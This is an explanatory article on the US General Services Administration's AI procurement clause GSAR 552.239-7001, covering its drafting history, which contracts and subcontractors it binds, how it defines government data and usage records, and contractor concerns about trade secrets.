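# The US General Services Administration's contract clause for buying AI (GSAR 552.239-7001)

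## What GSA issued, and how the text was reached

GSAR 552.239-7001 is a contract clause that sets terms for selling the US government large language models (LLMs), AI models that generate text and other output from prompts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the government, issued the clause on 28 September 2026, and its contracting staff have had to use it since 19 October. The clause limits what suppliers may do with government data. It also covers foreign control of models, the accuracy of their answers, the government's right to test them and the notice a supplier must give when a model changes. GSA published two drafts before issuing this text, and it has not yet put the clause through the formal process for making a regulation.

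### GSA, its contracts and its clauses

A federal agency that needs software can run its own competition or place an order under a contract that GSA has already negotiated. The best known of these contracts make up the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS, or "the Schedule"), a catalogue in which suppliers list products at agreed terms and prices. GSA also runs Governmentwide Acquisition Contracts, mostly for information technology, and OASIS+, a family of contracts for professional services. The Schedule matters particularly to AI companies because, according to FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*, OneGov runs through it. OneGov is the program through which major AI companies supply federal agencies at deep discounts.

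Terms that GSA writes for its own contracts therefore reach agencies that did not help write them, and they may spread further as others copy them. "Once people see that there's a template, they tend to follow it," Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist and associate dean at George Washington University, told FedScoop.

Much of a federal contract is standard text. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) contains clauses for the whole government, and GSA adds its own in a supplement, the General Services Acquisition Regulation (GSAR). Each clause comes with a "prescription", which is an instruction for the contracting officer (the official with authority to sign, change and end a contract) on when to insert it. A clause binds a company because the company signs a contract containing it. The government's remedies are also contractual. Under GSAR 552.239-7001, it can suspend use of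 the product or end the contract for cause.

### A class deviation, with rulemaking to follow

An agency normally changes its contracting rules by notice and comment. It publishes the proposed text in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal), collects public comments, and then publishes a final rule that enters the Code of Federal Regulations. Kelsey Hayes, a lawyer who advises government contractors, told FedScoop that changes to the GSAR have historically come with a comment period of 30 to 60 days.

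A class deviation is an approved departure from the published acquisition rules for a whole group of contracts, which an agency can use before any formal rulemaking. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, approved GSA's deviations in memo RGO-2026-01, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). The memo dates from January 2026, and GSA has updated it several times since. In it, Koses instructed GSA's contracting staff to follow the deviation text in place of the codified text. Each deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or incorporates it into the GSAR. GSA keeps the current wording in a PDF on a government website and updates the file as new parts take effect.

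The clause binds a supplier in much the same way as a codified one would. But because it is a deviation, GSA can revise it without first publishing a proposal and waiting for comments, so a company that redesigns its product around the current wording risks having that wording change.

The memo contains a long new clause, which is unusual because the memo is part of a campaign to shorten procurement rules. Executive Order 14275, "Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement", and a follow-up memo from the White House budget office require agencies to minimize rules that lack a basis in statute or executive order, are not essential to sound procurement, or do not match the model text of a parallel overhaul of the FAR. GSA planned to release its own deviations through fiscal year 2026, which ended two days after the AI clause came out. Under the numbering rules in Koses's memo, the "70" in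 7001 marks the clause as a GSA rule that implements no particular FAR section. The basis for adding it is a sentence that lets deviations include language required by an executive order or a budget-office memorandum. That sentence clearly covers the parts of the clause that trace back to such documents, but it is less obvious that it covers the rest.

GSA issued the update containing the AI clause on Monday, 28 September (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to use it in new solicitations from 19 October. GSA probably didn't choose that date with AI in mind, since the July version of the memo had already assigned it to a batch of other GSAR parts. Officers may decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts. If they do, the GSAR's general conventions call for "appropriate consideration", meaning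 that the contractor should get something of value in return for the change. GSA also plans to add the clause to existing Schedule contracts through MAS Refresh 34, one of its numbered updates to the Schedule.

GSA has not set a date for the rulemaking. The law firm Wiley told its clients to expect publication in the Federal Register later (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). As of 27 November, Zava still described the rulemaking as yet to happen (*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, 2026). In the meantime, GSA is taking comments through a feedback form. It does not expect to post marked-up comparisons showing what changed, and Koses encouraged readers to have an AI tool compare the texts.

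### The 2025 memo behind the drafts

GSA had existing federal policy to work from. On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage, issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) explains that an executive order of January 2025 had directed OMB to revise the previous administration's memo on buying AI. The White House (2025) presented the new policy as a way to reduce delays. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI.

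M-25-22 nonetheless told agencies to write contracts that restrict suppliers from training models on nonpublic agency data and that guard against "vendor lock-in", where a customer cannot leave a supplier without losing data or starting over. It also stated a preference for American AI. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley, treats M-25-22 as the authority for GSA's first draft, and much of that draft follows the memo's headings. The draft's other main source was a July 2025 executive order against what it called "woke AI".

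OMB's memo set a policy "to buy American and to maximize the use of" domestic AI products. GSA's March draft went further and banned outright any AI components made or controlled by non-US entities, but the June draft went back to "maximize". The memo is why GSA wrote a clause and chose the subjects it did, but it doesn't account for how strict each version was.

### From the March draft to the September text

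The dates below rest on GSA's own notices, on Wiley's alerts to its clients and on FedScoop's reporting.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | GSA posts the March draft in its notice for Schedule Refresh 31, with comments due on 20 March |
| 19 March | GSA moves the deadline to 3 April and takes the clause out of Refresh 31 |
| 17 June | GSA publishes the June draft in the Federal Register (91 FR 36559) |
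| 14 July | GSA holds a public listening session in Washington |
| 3 August | Comments close, with more than 75 received |
| 28 September | GSA issues the final text as a class deviation |
| 19 October | Use of the clause becomes mandatory in new solicitations |

The March draft took contractors by surprise. GSA attached it to a routine notice of Schedule changes, and subscribers to Schedule updates learned of it from an automated email on a Friday evening. There seems to have been no other announcement. GSA gave the public two weeks to comment on the nine-page text and proposed to give existing contractors 60 days to accept the change, instead of the standard 90. Jennifer Aubel, a consultant who had worked on GSA contracts for nearly 20 years, told FedScoop that she had never seen a change of this size arrive that way and would have expected formal rulemaking. Tillipman called the draft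 "governance by sledgehammer". She thought government rules for AI were overdue, but objected that GSA had forced too many competing agendas into one document and sent it out through a commercial channel.

Several accounts instead date the first draft to January. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), another Wiley alert, attributes the January date to GSA, while Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe one draft in January and a second in March. iQuasar's *Draft*, a forum repost of the Refresh 31 notice with its update log, has entries for the notice from 28 January, but the entry adding the draft AI terms is dated 6 March. The draft itself is dated February 2026. The accounts probably differ because GSA counted from the notice and others counted from the day the text appeared.

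GSA changed its method in June, publishing the new draft in the Federal Register, allowing nearly seven weeks for comment and scheduling a public meeting. It also asked the public specific questions, including whether it had fixed the first draft's excessive breadth and whether contractors understood how to pass the clause's duties on to their suppliers. In May, Laura Stanton, the acting head of the GSA branch that runs these contracts, had told a contractors' conference that the early feedback helped the agency understand the "pain points", according to Federal News Network's *GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs* (2026).

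GSA could follow the June notice with something other than a final rule, although the Federal Register classes the notice as a "proposed rule" and most lawyers and reporters called it one. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) describes the exercise as gathering feedback on a draft clause before "future action (e.g., deviation and/or formal rulemaking)". So the summer's comments did not complete the notice-and-comment process for a regulation. GSA has promised another comment period when it starts the rulemaking. Commenters who did not get the changes they wanted can try again then, but the text will already be in contracts.

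The clause's scope narrowed during drafting. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to any purchase of "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", but the June draft covered only LLMs that would process government data. The September text keeps that focus and applies to subcontractors only if they handle the data.

### The listening session and the summer's comments

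George Washington University's law school hosted the three-hour listening session on 14 July, in person and online. Federal News Network had counted only six comments in the first three weeks and expected the rest to follow the meeting. The mood was better than in March. Washington Technology's *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026) reported that speakers told GSA the new draft improved on the old one but needed clearer definitions and a closer fit with commercial practice.

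GSA's officials mostly listened, asking for concrete suggestions and for the costs and consequences of the current wording. According to Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm that summarized the session, they acknowledged that the draft was not final and that the central difficulty was working out who is responsible for each duty in a supply chain that keeps changing. One company may build a model, a second host it, a third adapt it for an agency and a fourth hold the contract. Stanton defended the project in general terms, saying "We must protect the people's data" and adding that agencies also had to be able to adopt AI quickly and with confidence (FedScoop, *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say*, 2026).

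Palantir, a software company whose platforms often run other firms' models, opposed the clause most bluntly. Menaka Kalaskar, who heads its US government legal and contracting team, told the session that no statute or other rule required the clause and that its terms were "fundamentally incompatible" with the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, the 1994 law that pushes agencies to buy commercial products on commercial terms. She warned that if the major developers refused GSA's terms, agencies would have to look for the best models outside GSA's contracts. She added that if the government needed such a clause, it could put one in the FAR overhaul.

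Palantir then went further and formally urged GSA in a written comment to withdraw the rule altogether, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir argued that GSA has no independent authority to make a governmentwide rule, that the clause was hostile to commercial practice, and that it conflicted with the Trump administration's own priorities.

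The objection about authority has some merit. GSA's contracts serve agencies that GSA does not run, and a clause in all of them comes close to a government-wide rule without going through the council that maintains the FAR. One industry executive raised a similar concern with Federal News Network, asking how the clause would apply when the Defense Department orders through GSA. But Kalaskar's own warning weakens the argument, because if agencies can take their business to other contracts, GSA is setting terms for its own contracts, which is its job. Whether agencies can switch in practice depends on whether those other contracts offer the same models at comparable prices. The complaint about priorities is harder to assess, because the administration has asked for fewer procurement rules but also asked for these particular rules in M-25-22 and the July 2025 order.

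Few of the other commenters Will quoted went as far. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia objected to particular provisions, especially the treatment of models that anyone can download. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, warned of a "chilling effect" on the use of AI. These commenters wanted the clause fixed, and GSA acted on a number of their requests.

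### How people received the final text

The first reactions to the final text were warmer than those of the summer. In a statement quoted in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, called the clause "a significant improvement from prior draft versions". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, saw "many improvements" but thought that several terms could still keep companies out of the government market. A GSA spokesperson said the agency had been "highly collaborative throughout this rulemaking process". That fairly describes the months from June onwards, when GSA published its draft properly, held a meeting and rewrote the terms that drew the most complaints, but it fits March poorly, when GSA allowed two weeks for comment and extended the period only after companies objected. The spokesperson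 mentioned clearer definitions and commercial workability but did not address Palantir's challenge to GSA's authority. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond when Will asked for comment on the final text, and Microsoft declined to comment.

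## Which contracts and which companies the clause binds

The clause applies based on what an agency is buying, so it usually does not cover a supplier's own use of AI. The March draft would have covered both the AI an agency buys and the AI a supplier uses itself. The September text is narrower than either draft in most respects, but it covers office software that the June draft would probably have exempted.

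### The test for coverage

Wiley's alert on the September text, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describes the contracts that the clause covers. Broken into steps, the test is:

1. The government is buying an LLM, a generative assistant, a chatbot, an agentic system (one that carries out tasks as well as answering questions), an LLM-enabled document or productivity tool, or something similar.
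2. LLM functionality is a material feature of the product.
3. Government Data goes into the LLM or comes out of it. Government Data is, roughly, what the government submits to the model and what the model produces for it.

The clause applies only if the answer is yes at every step. Wiley's summary gives no threshold for "material", and the sentence containing the word can be read in two ways. The materiality condition may apply to every product on the list, or only to the "similar systems" at the end of it. If it applies only to the similar systems, the clause covers a document tool because the list names document tools, however small a part the LLM plays. The difference won't matter for a chatbot, which can't work without its LLM, but people may well argue over a word processor whose only LLM feature is a button for rewriting a paragraph.

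Wiley also describes the clause as "self-deleting", meaning that it stays in the printed contract but has no effect when its conditions are not met, so nobody has to negotiate its removal. The clause has no effect if the contractor uses LLMs only in its own internal systems. It also has no effect if the product has an LLM function that the government does not require, does not access and does not use to process Government Data.

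The device suits the Schedule, where one contract may list a great many products and a contracting officer can't easily tell which of them contain an LLM. The officer can insert the clause without first working out whether it applies. But the supplier then has to judge that for itself, and a wrong guess may become clear only after a breach. Whether the clause applies can also change during the contract, for instance when an agency starts using a feature it had ignored.

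Contracting officers can override the exemption for tools that a contractor uses internally. Will reports that the exemption holds as long as the contractor neither delivers the tool to the government nor gives the government access to it, "unless otherwise identified by the contracting officer". She mentions no criteria or deadline for using this power. Bidders can price the extra duties if the officer identifies the tool in the solicitation, but identifying it halfway through the work is likely to cause a dispute about who pays.

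### How the drafts drew the line

The March draft's instruction to contracting officers mentioned only purchases of AI, but the clause's own terms were broader. A contractor was responsible for another company's AI system if it was "providing or using" that system "as part of performance of this contract", and it had 30 days from award to disclose every AI system used in the work. The definition of AI came from a statute and was not limited to LLMs. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* therefore warned that the clause would cover AI that a contractor used as well as AI that it supplied. On that reading, a company that installed alarm systems and used a machine-learning tool to sort its service calls might have had to disclose that tool to GSA.

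GSA narrowed the June draft to LLMs that process government data. It also exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products and those incidental to a contract's main purpose. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, give word processors and navigation tools as examples of such products.

A contractor that used an LLM to do its work could still fall under the June draft. Ramsden and Loring, of the law firm Jones Walker, called this "the sleeper issue", because a company selling sensors or professional services might pass government data through a third party's LLM without thinking of itself as an AI supplier. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also said the draft set requirements for contractors "providing or using LLMs". Many such companies hold GSA contracts,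 especially under OASIS+. Alston & Bird noted that GSA meant the clause to cover OASIS+ as well.

The June draft was also hard to apply in borderline cases. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) called the phrase "processed by" an LLM ambiguous. The exemption for incidental LLMs was similarly unclear, since whether an LLM counted as incidental depended on how one described the contract's purpose. An LLM that summarizes interview notes is incidental to a contract for advice, but perhaps less so to a contract for a written summary of 400 interviews.

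By September GSA had made the clause's coverage depend on what the government is buying rather than on which tools handle its data. Both sides can usually tell from an order what is being bought, which is much easier than tracing every tool that touches a file during a two-year project. But this leaves a gap in protection, because the clause normally covers only an agency's own chatbot, even though a sensitive file faces much the same risks in a consultant's.

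### Four purchases

There is little doubt that the clause applies when an agency subscribes to a chatbot for its staff, whether it buys from the model's developer or from a reseller. The list names chatbots, the LLM is the whole product, and employees submit Government Data whenever they type a question about their work.

A consultancy that drafts reports with its own LLM is probably outside the clause. Say an agency hires a firm to review a grant program. The firm's analysts load the agency's files into an LLM that the firm licenses, edit the resulting draft and deliver a PDF. The agency buys the report, and only the firm uses the LLM. Under the June draft, the firm would have had to argue that its LLM was incidental. Now the clause could apply only if the contracting officer identifies the tool as covered. If the clause doesn't apply, neither does its ban on training models with the agency's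 data, though other contract terms on handling government information may still bind the firm.

Small changes to the arrangement could alter that result. If the consultancy gives agency staff a login to question the files themselves, the government has access to the tool and the exemption no longer applies. The answer is less clear if the firm sets up an agent that reads new grant files each week and emails the agency a summary that nobody has edited. The use looks internal because the agency never opens the tool, but the agency is paying for regular LLM output, which looks much like buying an LLM service. The firm would do well to get the contracting officer's answer in writing before the work starts.

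The June draft's exemption for embedded LLMs would probably have covered the office suite with an AI assistant, and BSA, a trade association for software companies, asked GSA to widen it. The September text instead expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, as Will reported, so the clause applies if agency staff draft letters with the assistant. The reversal makes sense if the aim is to protect data, because an assistant inside a word processor may handle more of an agency's drafts than a separate chatbot does. As a result, suppliers of very ordinary software now need to know the clause.

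It is unclear how much of the suite the clause governs. The definition of Government Data refers to what goes into and comes out of the LLM, which suggests that the clause doesn't cover a spreadsheet the assistant never touches. But some assistants can search a user's whole mailbox and document store to answer a single question. Their suppliers can't easily predict which documents the LLM will process, and may find it simpler to treat everything the assistant can search as covered.

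The last purchase is software with an LLM feature that nobody uses, such as an accounting package with a button for summarizing invoices. If the agency did not ask for the feature and its staff do not use it, the clause deletes itself. A supplier relying on this needs some way to show that the feature stayed off. A switch that lets the agency's administrator disable it would help. Without one, an employee who clicks the button has arguably accessed the LLM and given it Government Data, and the supplier would have to argue instead that the LLM is not a material feature. Features that run in the background are riskier because, if an update makes the package use an LLM to categorize every invoice as it arrives, the LLM processes government records without any employee asking it to.

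### Companies below the prime contractor

The government contracts only with the prime contractor. If a subcontractor that hosts a model misuses an agency's data, the agency generally has no contract with that subcontractor to enforce. Procurement rules address this through flowdown, which requires the prime contractor to include a clause's requirements in its subcontracts, and subcontractors to include them in theirs.

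The March draft put everyone below the prime contractor in a single category, "Service Provider". This covered any entity that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system" without being a party to the contract, whether or not it was a subcontractor. The prime contractor was responsible for every Service Provider's adherence to the clause, and had to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing one. The developer of a model, the cloud company running it and the company licensing it therefore had largely the same duties.

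In June GSA replaced this category with four roles, each with its own flowdown terms: LLM Developer, LLM System Operator, LLM System Integrator and LLM Service Provider. Ramsden and Loring thought this more sophisticated than the March version, but pointed out that prime contractors would have to work out which roles applied to each company in their supply chain. A developer that hosts its own model and sells access to it would seem to fill at least three of the roles.

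The duties also extended to companies that might have no dealings with the prime contractor, which was the larger difficulty. Letson and colleagues described requirements running through the entire supply chain, including to companies "who may not be party to the prime contract". The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that downloads such a model may never have spoken to its developer, so there is no subcontract in which to put GSA's terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued more generally that integrators and users can answer only for what they control.

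Commenters agreed that the roles were a problem but disagreed about whom GSA should exempt. BSA wanted the clause limited to LLM developers. It argued that service providers were unlikely to be able to comply and should be covered only if they built and ran custom systems for the government. Nvidia, which publishes models for others to download, wanted nearly the opposite. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, in a comment that Will quoted.

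GSA could not satisfy both, and the September text is much nearer to Nvidia's position. Nvidia's argument is strong for duties about data, because a developer that never receives an agency's prompts can't train on them, leak them or delete them, while the company hosting the model can. The argument is weaker for the clause's other subjects, because only the developer knows in detail how it trained a model and tested it for bias, regardless of who holds the government's data. Nvidia also had an interest in a rule that would relieve companies that publish downloadable models from duties under the clause, though that doesn't make its point about data wrong.

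### The September rule on subcontractors

GSA replaced the four definitions with a single definition of "Subcontractor". According to Wiley's alert, a company must meet two conditions to count as one. It must supply goods or services for the contract, either to the prime contractor directly or to a company further down the chain, and it must process, transmit or handle Government Data. The definition applies regardless of what the companies call their relationship, so a developer cannot avoid it by calling itself a licensor.

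The prime contractor must pass the clause down only to subcontractors that both handle Government Data and carry out AI design, AI development, AI deployment, or operation and monitoring tasks for an LLM that processes that data as part of the purchase. The task names match headings in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that the March draft also cited. The tasks overlap heavily with the abandoned roles, but a company no longer needs to be assigned a role to be covered. Prime contractors need not pass down certain foreign-control terms for some open models.

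Whether the clause binds a model's developer depends on whether the developer runs the model for the agency. If the agency's prompts go to the developer's servers, the developer handles Government Data and operates the LLM, so the prime contractor must flow the clause down to it. If a cloud company instead downloads the same model and runs it for the agency, the cloud company takes on the clause's duties, and the developer sees no data and is not a subcontractor. A telecommunications company carrying the agency's traffic transmits Government Data but does no AI work, so the clause does not flow down to it.

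The rule is less clear about companies that supply parts of an AI system. Many products use a separate search tool to find relevant documents and pass them to the LLM. The company running that tool plainly handles Government Data, but it may never work with the LLM, so it is debatable whether its work counts as "AI deployment". BSA had asked GSA to exclude retrieval mechanisms and knowledge bases, and Wiley's account of the final text mentions no such exclusion. The rule is also unclear about a contractor that installs a model and then leaves. That contractor has done deployment work, but it is a subcontractor only if it handled Government Data in the process, perhaps while testing the system on real files.

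### What the prime contractor has to do

The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. According to Wiley, it must use "best efforts" to conduct due diligence when it selects and oversees subcontractors, and must notify the contracting officer of material violations within 72 hours. It demonstrates compliance through its flowdown terms, records of its own checks, and attestations, which are subcontractors' formal statements that they meet the requirements. Wiley does not list a duty to inspect a subcontractor's systems, and most prime contractors could not inspect a major AI developer's systems anyway. An attestation gives the government a paper trail and lets the prime contractor blame the subcontractor for a violation, but it is much weaker as evidence of what happens to the data.

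Lawyers may disagree about whether "best efforts" made the duty heavier. Will presents it as a step up from the June draft, which required prime contractors to exercise "due diligence" over developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Wiley's phrasing, best efforts *to conduct* due diligence, could support the opposite view, because a duty to try hard to investigate is softer than a duty to investigate. American courts have not settled on one meaning for "best efforts", and some treat it as little different from reasonable efforts. But the clause requires only "reasonable efforts" on the factual accuracy of an LLM's answers. Since the drafter used both phrases, "best" presumably means something more, and prime contractors would be unwise to plan on the softer reading.

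When a requirement depends on how the model is configured, the clause also requires the contractor to provide guidance, documentation and the technical capability to comply. For example, if an agency's administrator controls how long the system keeps conversations, the contractor would have to supply a working setting and explain it. This partly addresses the Coalition's objection about control, since the clause accounts for the fact that the customer may configure the product, but it does less for a prime contractor whose problem lies with the developer.

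That problem is most acute for resellers. A reseller may hold a Schedule contract, take orders for a well-known model and never see a prompt. If it worked under another prime contractor, it would not count as a subcontractor, because it handles no Government Data. As the prime contractor, however, it is responsible for the whole clause. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the reseller must get the developer to accept GSA's terms, though the developer may be many times its size and may offer every customer the same standard agreement. Ramsden and Loring warned in June that such agreements "almost certainly conflict" with parts of the clause, including the ban on training with government data. They concluded that prime contractors would bear risks they do not fully control.

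The September changes do not remove that risk. According to Wiley, "best efforts" applies to vetting and oversight, but flowdown is mandatory. A reseller that asks for the terms, documents the request and is refused has therefore vetted its supplier properly but still lacks the contract it needs. It can either decline to sell the model or sell it and accept the risk, and neither option is attractive to a small company. It is also unclear how far careful vetting would protect a reseller if the developer signed the terms and then broke them.

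A reseller has little bargaining power on its own, but every GSA contractor offering the same hosted model needs the same terms from its developer. This gives the developer a reason to write one government agreement and offer it to all of them. Developers that already supply agencies through OneGov have an additional reason to do so. If developers refuse, the clause will mostly penalize resellers for the developers' decision.

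## What counts as government data, and what suppliers may do with it

The terms that a reseller has to get a developer to accept are largely about data. They limit what a company may do with Government Data, so every supplier has to work out what in its systems counts as Government Data. Prompts and answers are easy to classify, but chatbots also generate records that nobody typed or asked for, such as logs and timings, and much of the argument over the drafts was about those.

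### The definitions and the owners

Government Data consists of Data Inputs and Data Outputs. Data Inputs are what the government submits to the LLM. The March draft also included anything "created for" the government. The draft's examples were prompts, queries, instructions, system prompts, source data and knowledge bases, according to *AI for Government*, a Crowell & Moring client alert. A system prompt is standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation and users normally can't see.

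Data Outputs are what the LLM generates in performing the contract. In the March text, GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, they included metadata, logs, anonymized data and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), as well as the answers on the screen. Both drafts made an exception for technical data such as performance metrics, token counts and processing times, but only if the data contained no "government usage context", a phrase neither draft defined.

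In September, GSA defined Government Usage Context as a record, or a group of records, that exists because the government used the LLM under the contract. It must also either reveal how the government works or reasonably support a "material inference" about the government's nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA also widened the exceptions to Data Outputs, and that those exceptions now cover "technical system-level generated information", underlying Background Data and other companies' proprietary data.

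Background Data is the supplier's own material. The June draft was the first to define it, and the September text extends the definition to proprietary content, reference materials, knowledge bases and other intellectual property. The material must predate the contract, or the supplier must have developed it independently of the contract.

Custom developments are what a supplier builds or adapts for the agency under the contract. The March draft listed modifications, customizations, configurations and enhancements, and excluded the supplier's background intellectual property. Jenner & Block read that list as covering the results of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. On that reading, a model fine-tuned under the contract would belong to the government.

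According to Alston & Bird, the June draft gave the government ownership of all Government Data and custom developments, and gave the supplier only a license to use the data. Ownership probably hasn't changed. Will mentions no change to it in her account of GSA's revisions, and suppliers must delete custom developments along with Government Data when a contract ends, which would be an odd requirement if suppliers owned those developments.

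### One prompt and the records it leaves

Suppose an analyst is preparing to buy satellite imagery for an agency. The analyst pastes a draft solicitation, the document that will invite companies to bid, into the agency's chatbot and asks which passages are unclear. The draft is sensitive because a company that saw it weeks early would have more time than its rivals to prepare a bid. The chatbot's vendor might be one of the bidders.

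The prompt, including the pasted draft, is a Data Input, and the answer is a Data Output. The government owns both. If the chatbot supports its advice with a paragraph from the vendor's library of model contract terms, the library remains the vendor's Background Data. A long extract copied into the answer is harder to classify because it puts the vendor's words in an answer the government owns.

The vendor's hidden system prompt could fall into any of three categories, depending on who wrote it, when, and for whom. A prompt that the vendor wrote for all its customers before the contract is Background Data. Special instructions that the vendor wrote about the agency's procurement style are probably a custom development. Instructions that the agency's administrator typed into a settings page are a Data Input. System prompts often mix the three, so a vendor that cares about ownership should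 keep the parts in separate files.

The token count is a technical record. Tokens are the fragments of text that an LLM reads and writes, and vendors commonly bill by them. A count of 9,000 shows only that somebody submitted a long document, so the vendor can keep it for its own purposes.

Now suppose the vendor's log shows that the analyst's office made 140 queries about satellite imagery in October, after making none in September. The vendor has removed the text of the prompts and kept only the date, the office and a topic label. The agency hasn't announced a purchase, but anyone who reads the log could guess that one is coming. The log is Government Usage Context because it comes from the government's use of the LLM and lets readers infer nonpublic plans, so the vendor should treat it as Government Data. This assumes that the exception for technical records still excludes anything containing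 usage context, as it did in the drafts. It probably does, since GSA would otherwise have had little reason to define the term.

The vendor could find the same pattern by sorting its token counts by office and day. A record's type therefore doesn't determine its classification.

### The dispute over usage records

A vendor needs some usage records to keep the service running, since it can't trace a fault without error logs. It also wants them to improve the product. If users everywhere give up on a task at the same step, for example, that step is probably badly designed. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, explains that a typical commercial AI agreement lets the provider keep operational information about how customers use its product and apply the lessons to the version it sells to everyone. At the July listening session, commenters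 asked GSA to remove system-generated metadata and logs from Data Outputs.

The government is concerned that records that are harmless individually may be revealing in bulk. Tillipman's examples include abandoned tasks, a burst of activity at one agency and repeated use of a single feature, any of which might expose a weakness or a future need. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* criticizes GSA's ownership terms but accepts this concern. In its example, a defense agency suddenly runs thousands of queries about one foreign adversary, and a vendor that notices could prepare for the agency's next purchase before its competitors know of it.

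The vendor could gain that advantage while keeping a promise not to train on the agency's data, because it could still learn a great deal from what Tillipman calls "data dust", the trail that people leave when they use an AI tool. Neither article cites a vendor that has exploited usage records in this way, so the case for protecting the records rests on what they could reveal. That possibility seems enough to justify a rule, but it doesn't help much in deciding how strict the rule should be.

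The June draft left vendors to decide which records were too revealing and gave them no test for doing so. Tillipman proposed one at the July session and set it out in full in August. GSA adopted nearly all of it:

| Tillipman's test | The September definition |
|---|---|
| Does the information exist in its present form because of the government's use of the system under this contract? | The record exists because of that use. |
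| Does it show how the government works, and not only how the system performed? | The record shows how the government works, or it supports the inference described in the next row. |
| If no single record shows this, do the records together reasonably support a material inference about nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods? | One record, or several together, reasonably support such an inference. |

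The main difference is that Tillipman considered inferences only when no single record was revealing, whereas GSA's wording also covers inferences from a single record, which makes it slightly broader. GSA also omits her contrast with system performance, which vendors might have found useful when arguing about borderline logs.

Tillipman was "obviously thrilled" with the result, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). She thought the definition "helps clarify the line" between protecting sensitive information and spoiling the product or driving vendors away, but said "there's still a lot of work to do in this area".

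### Applying "material inference"

Tillipman meant vendors to apply the test to a whole stream of data before they start collecting it. A vendor would consider what the stream could foreseeably reveal in a particular deployment and at a particular level of detail. Checking what could be inferred from each line of a log would be impractical. GSA already does something similar for USAi, its own AI service, by setting rules in advance for how long it keeps different kinds of system data and how it may use them.

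Suppose the vendor in the example applies the test to three data streams. Average response time across all its customers reveals nothing about the agency, so the vendor can keep it. Daily query counts by office and topic reveal the agency's plans, so the vendor treats them as Government Data. Monthly token totals for the whole agency are harder to classify, because they show its workload, which the definition mentions, but may not do so in a way that matters to anyone.

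The word "material" should decide such cases, but GSA's definition, as Wiley reports it, doesn't specify what counts as material. In August, Tillipman had asked whether any inference about government use should count, or only one with operational significance or competitive value. She had also asked whether "the government" meant the agency placing the order or the government as a whole, since figures that reveal little about the whole government may reveal a lot about one agency. The definition refers only to "the Government", so it doesn't settle this either.

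What someone can infer also depends on what they already know. A salesperson who has followed the agency's budget for years might learn a great deal from a rise in queries about satellite imagery, even if the engineer who maintains the logs learns nothing. The word "reasonably" suggests an objective standard, so the vendor couldn't defend itself by showing that its engineer noticed nothing. It is less clear whether that standard assumes a reader with the sales team's knowledge.

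Enforcement is a bigger problem than vagueness, and a better definition can't fix it. The vendor makes the first decision about what counts as government data, inside its own systems. Tillipman pointed out that the June draft did not require the vendor to record that decision, the rule it applied or the records it left out. An agency could request existing documents, but it wouldn't know to ask about a log it had never heard of, and the vendor might have used or deleted the log before a dispute arose.

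The test is still usable. Contracting officers already decide whether prices are "fair and reasonable", an equally imprecise phrase, although Tillipman notes that the FAR gives them methods for doing it. Cautious vendors will probably treat anything that identifies an agency as Government Data and keep only figures pooled across many customers. They would lose some insight into how agencies use their products but have far fewer borderline cases to defend.

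### Prompts, logs and trade secrets

Contractors worried that broad definitions would also give the government their know-how. Much of an AI product's value can lie in its instructions. IPWatchdog describes a contractor spending millions of dollars to perfect a prompt that gets an LLM to reliably summarize messy military logistics data. Patent and copyright law probably wouldn't protect the prompt, so the contractor would have to rely on trade-secret law, which protects information only as long as its owner keeps it secret.

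The model reads the contractor's prompt and the government's files as a single text, and the logs may record, step by step, how it applied the prompt to the files. IPWatchdog argues that if the government owned those logs, it could give them to a cheaper competitor when the contract came up for renewal, and the competitor could copy the method.

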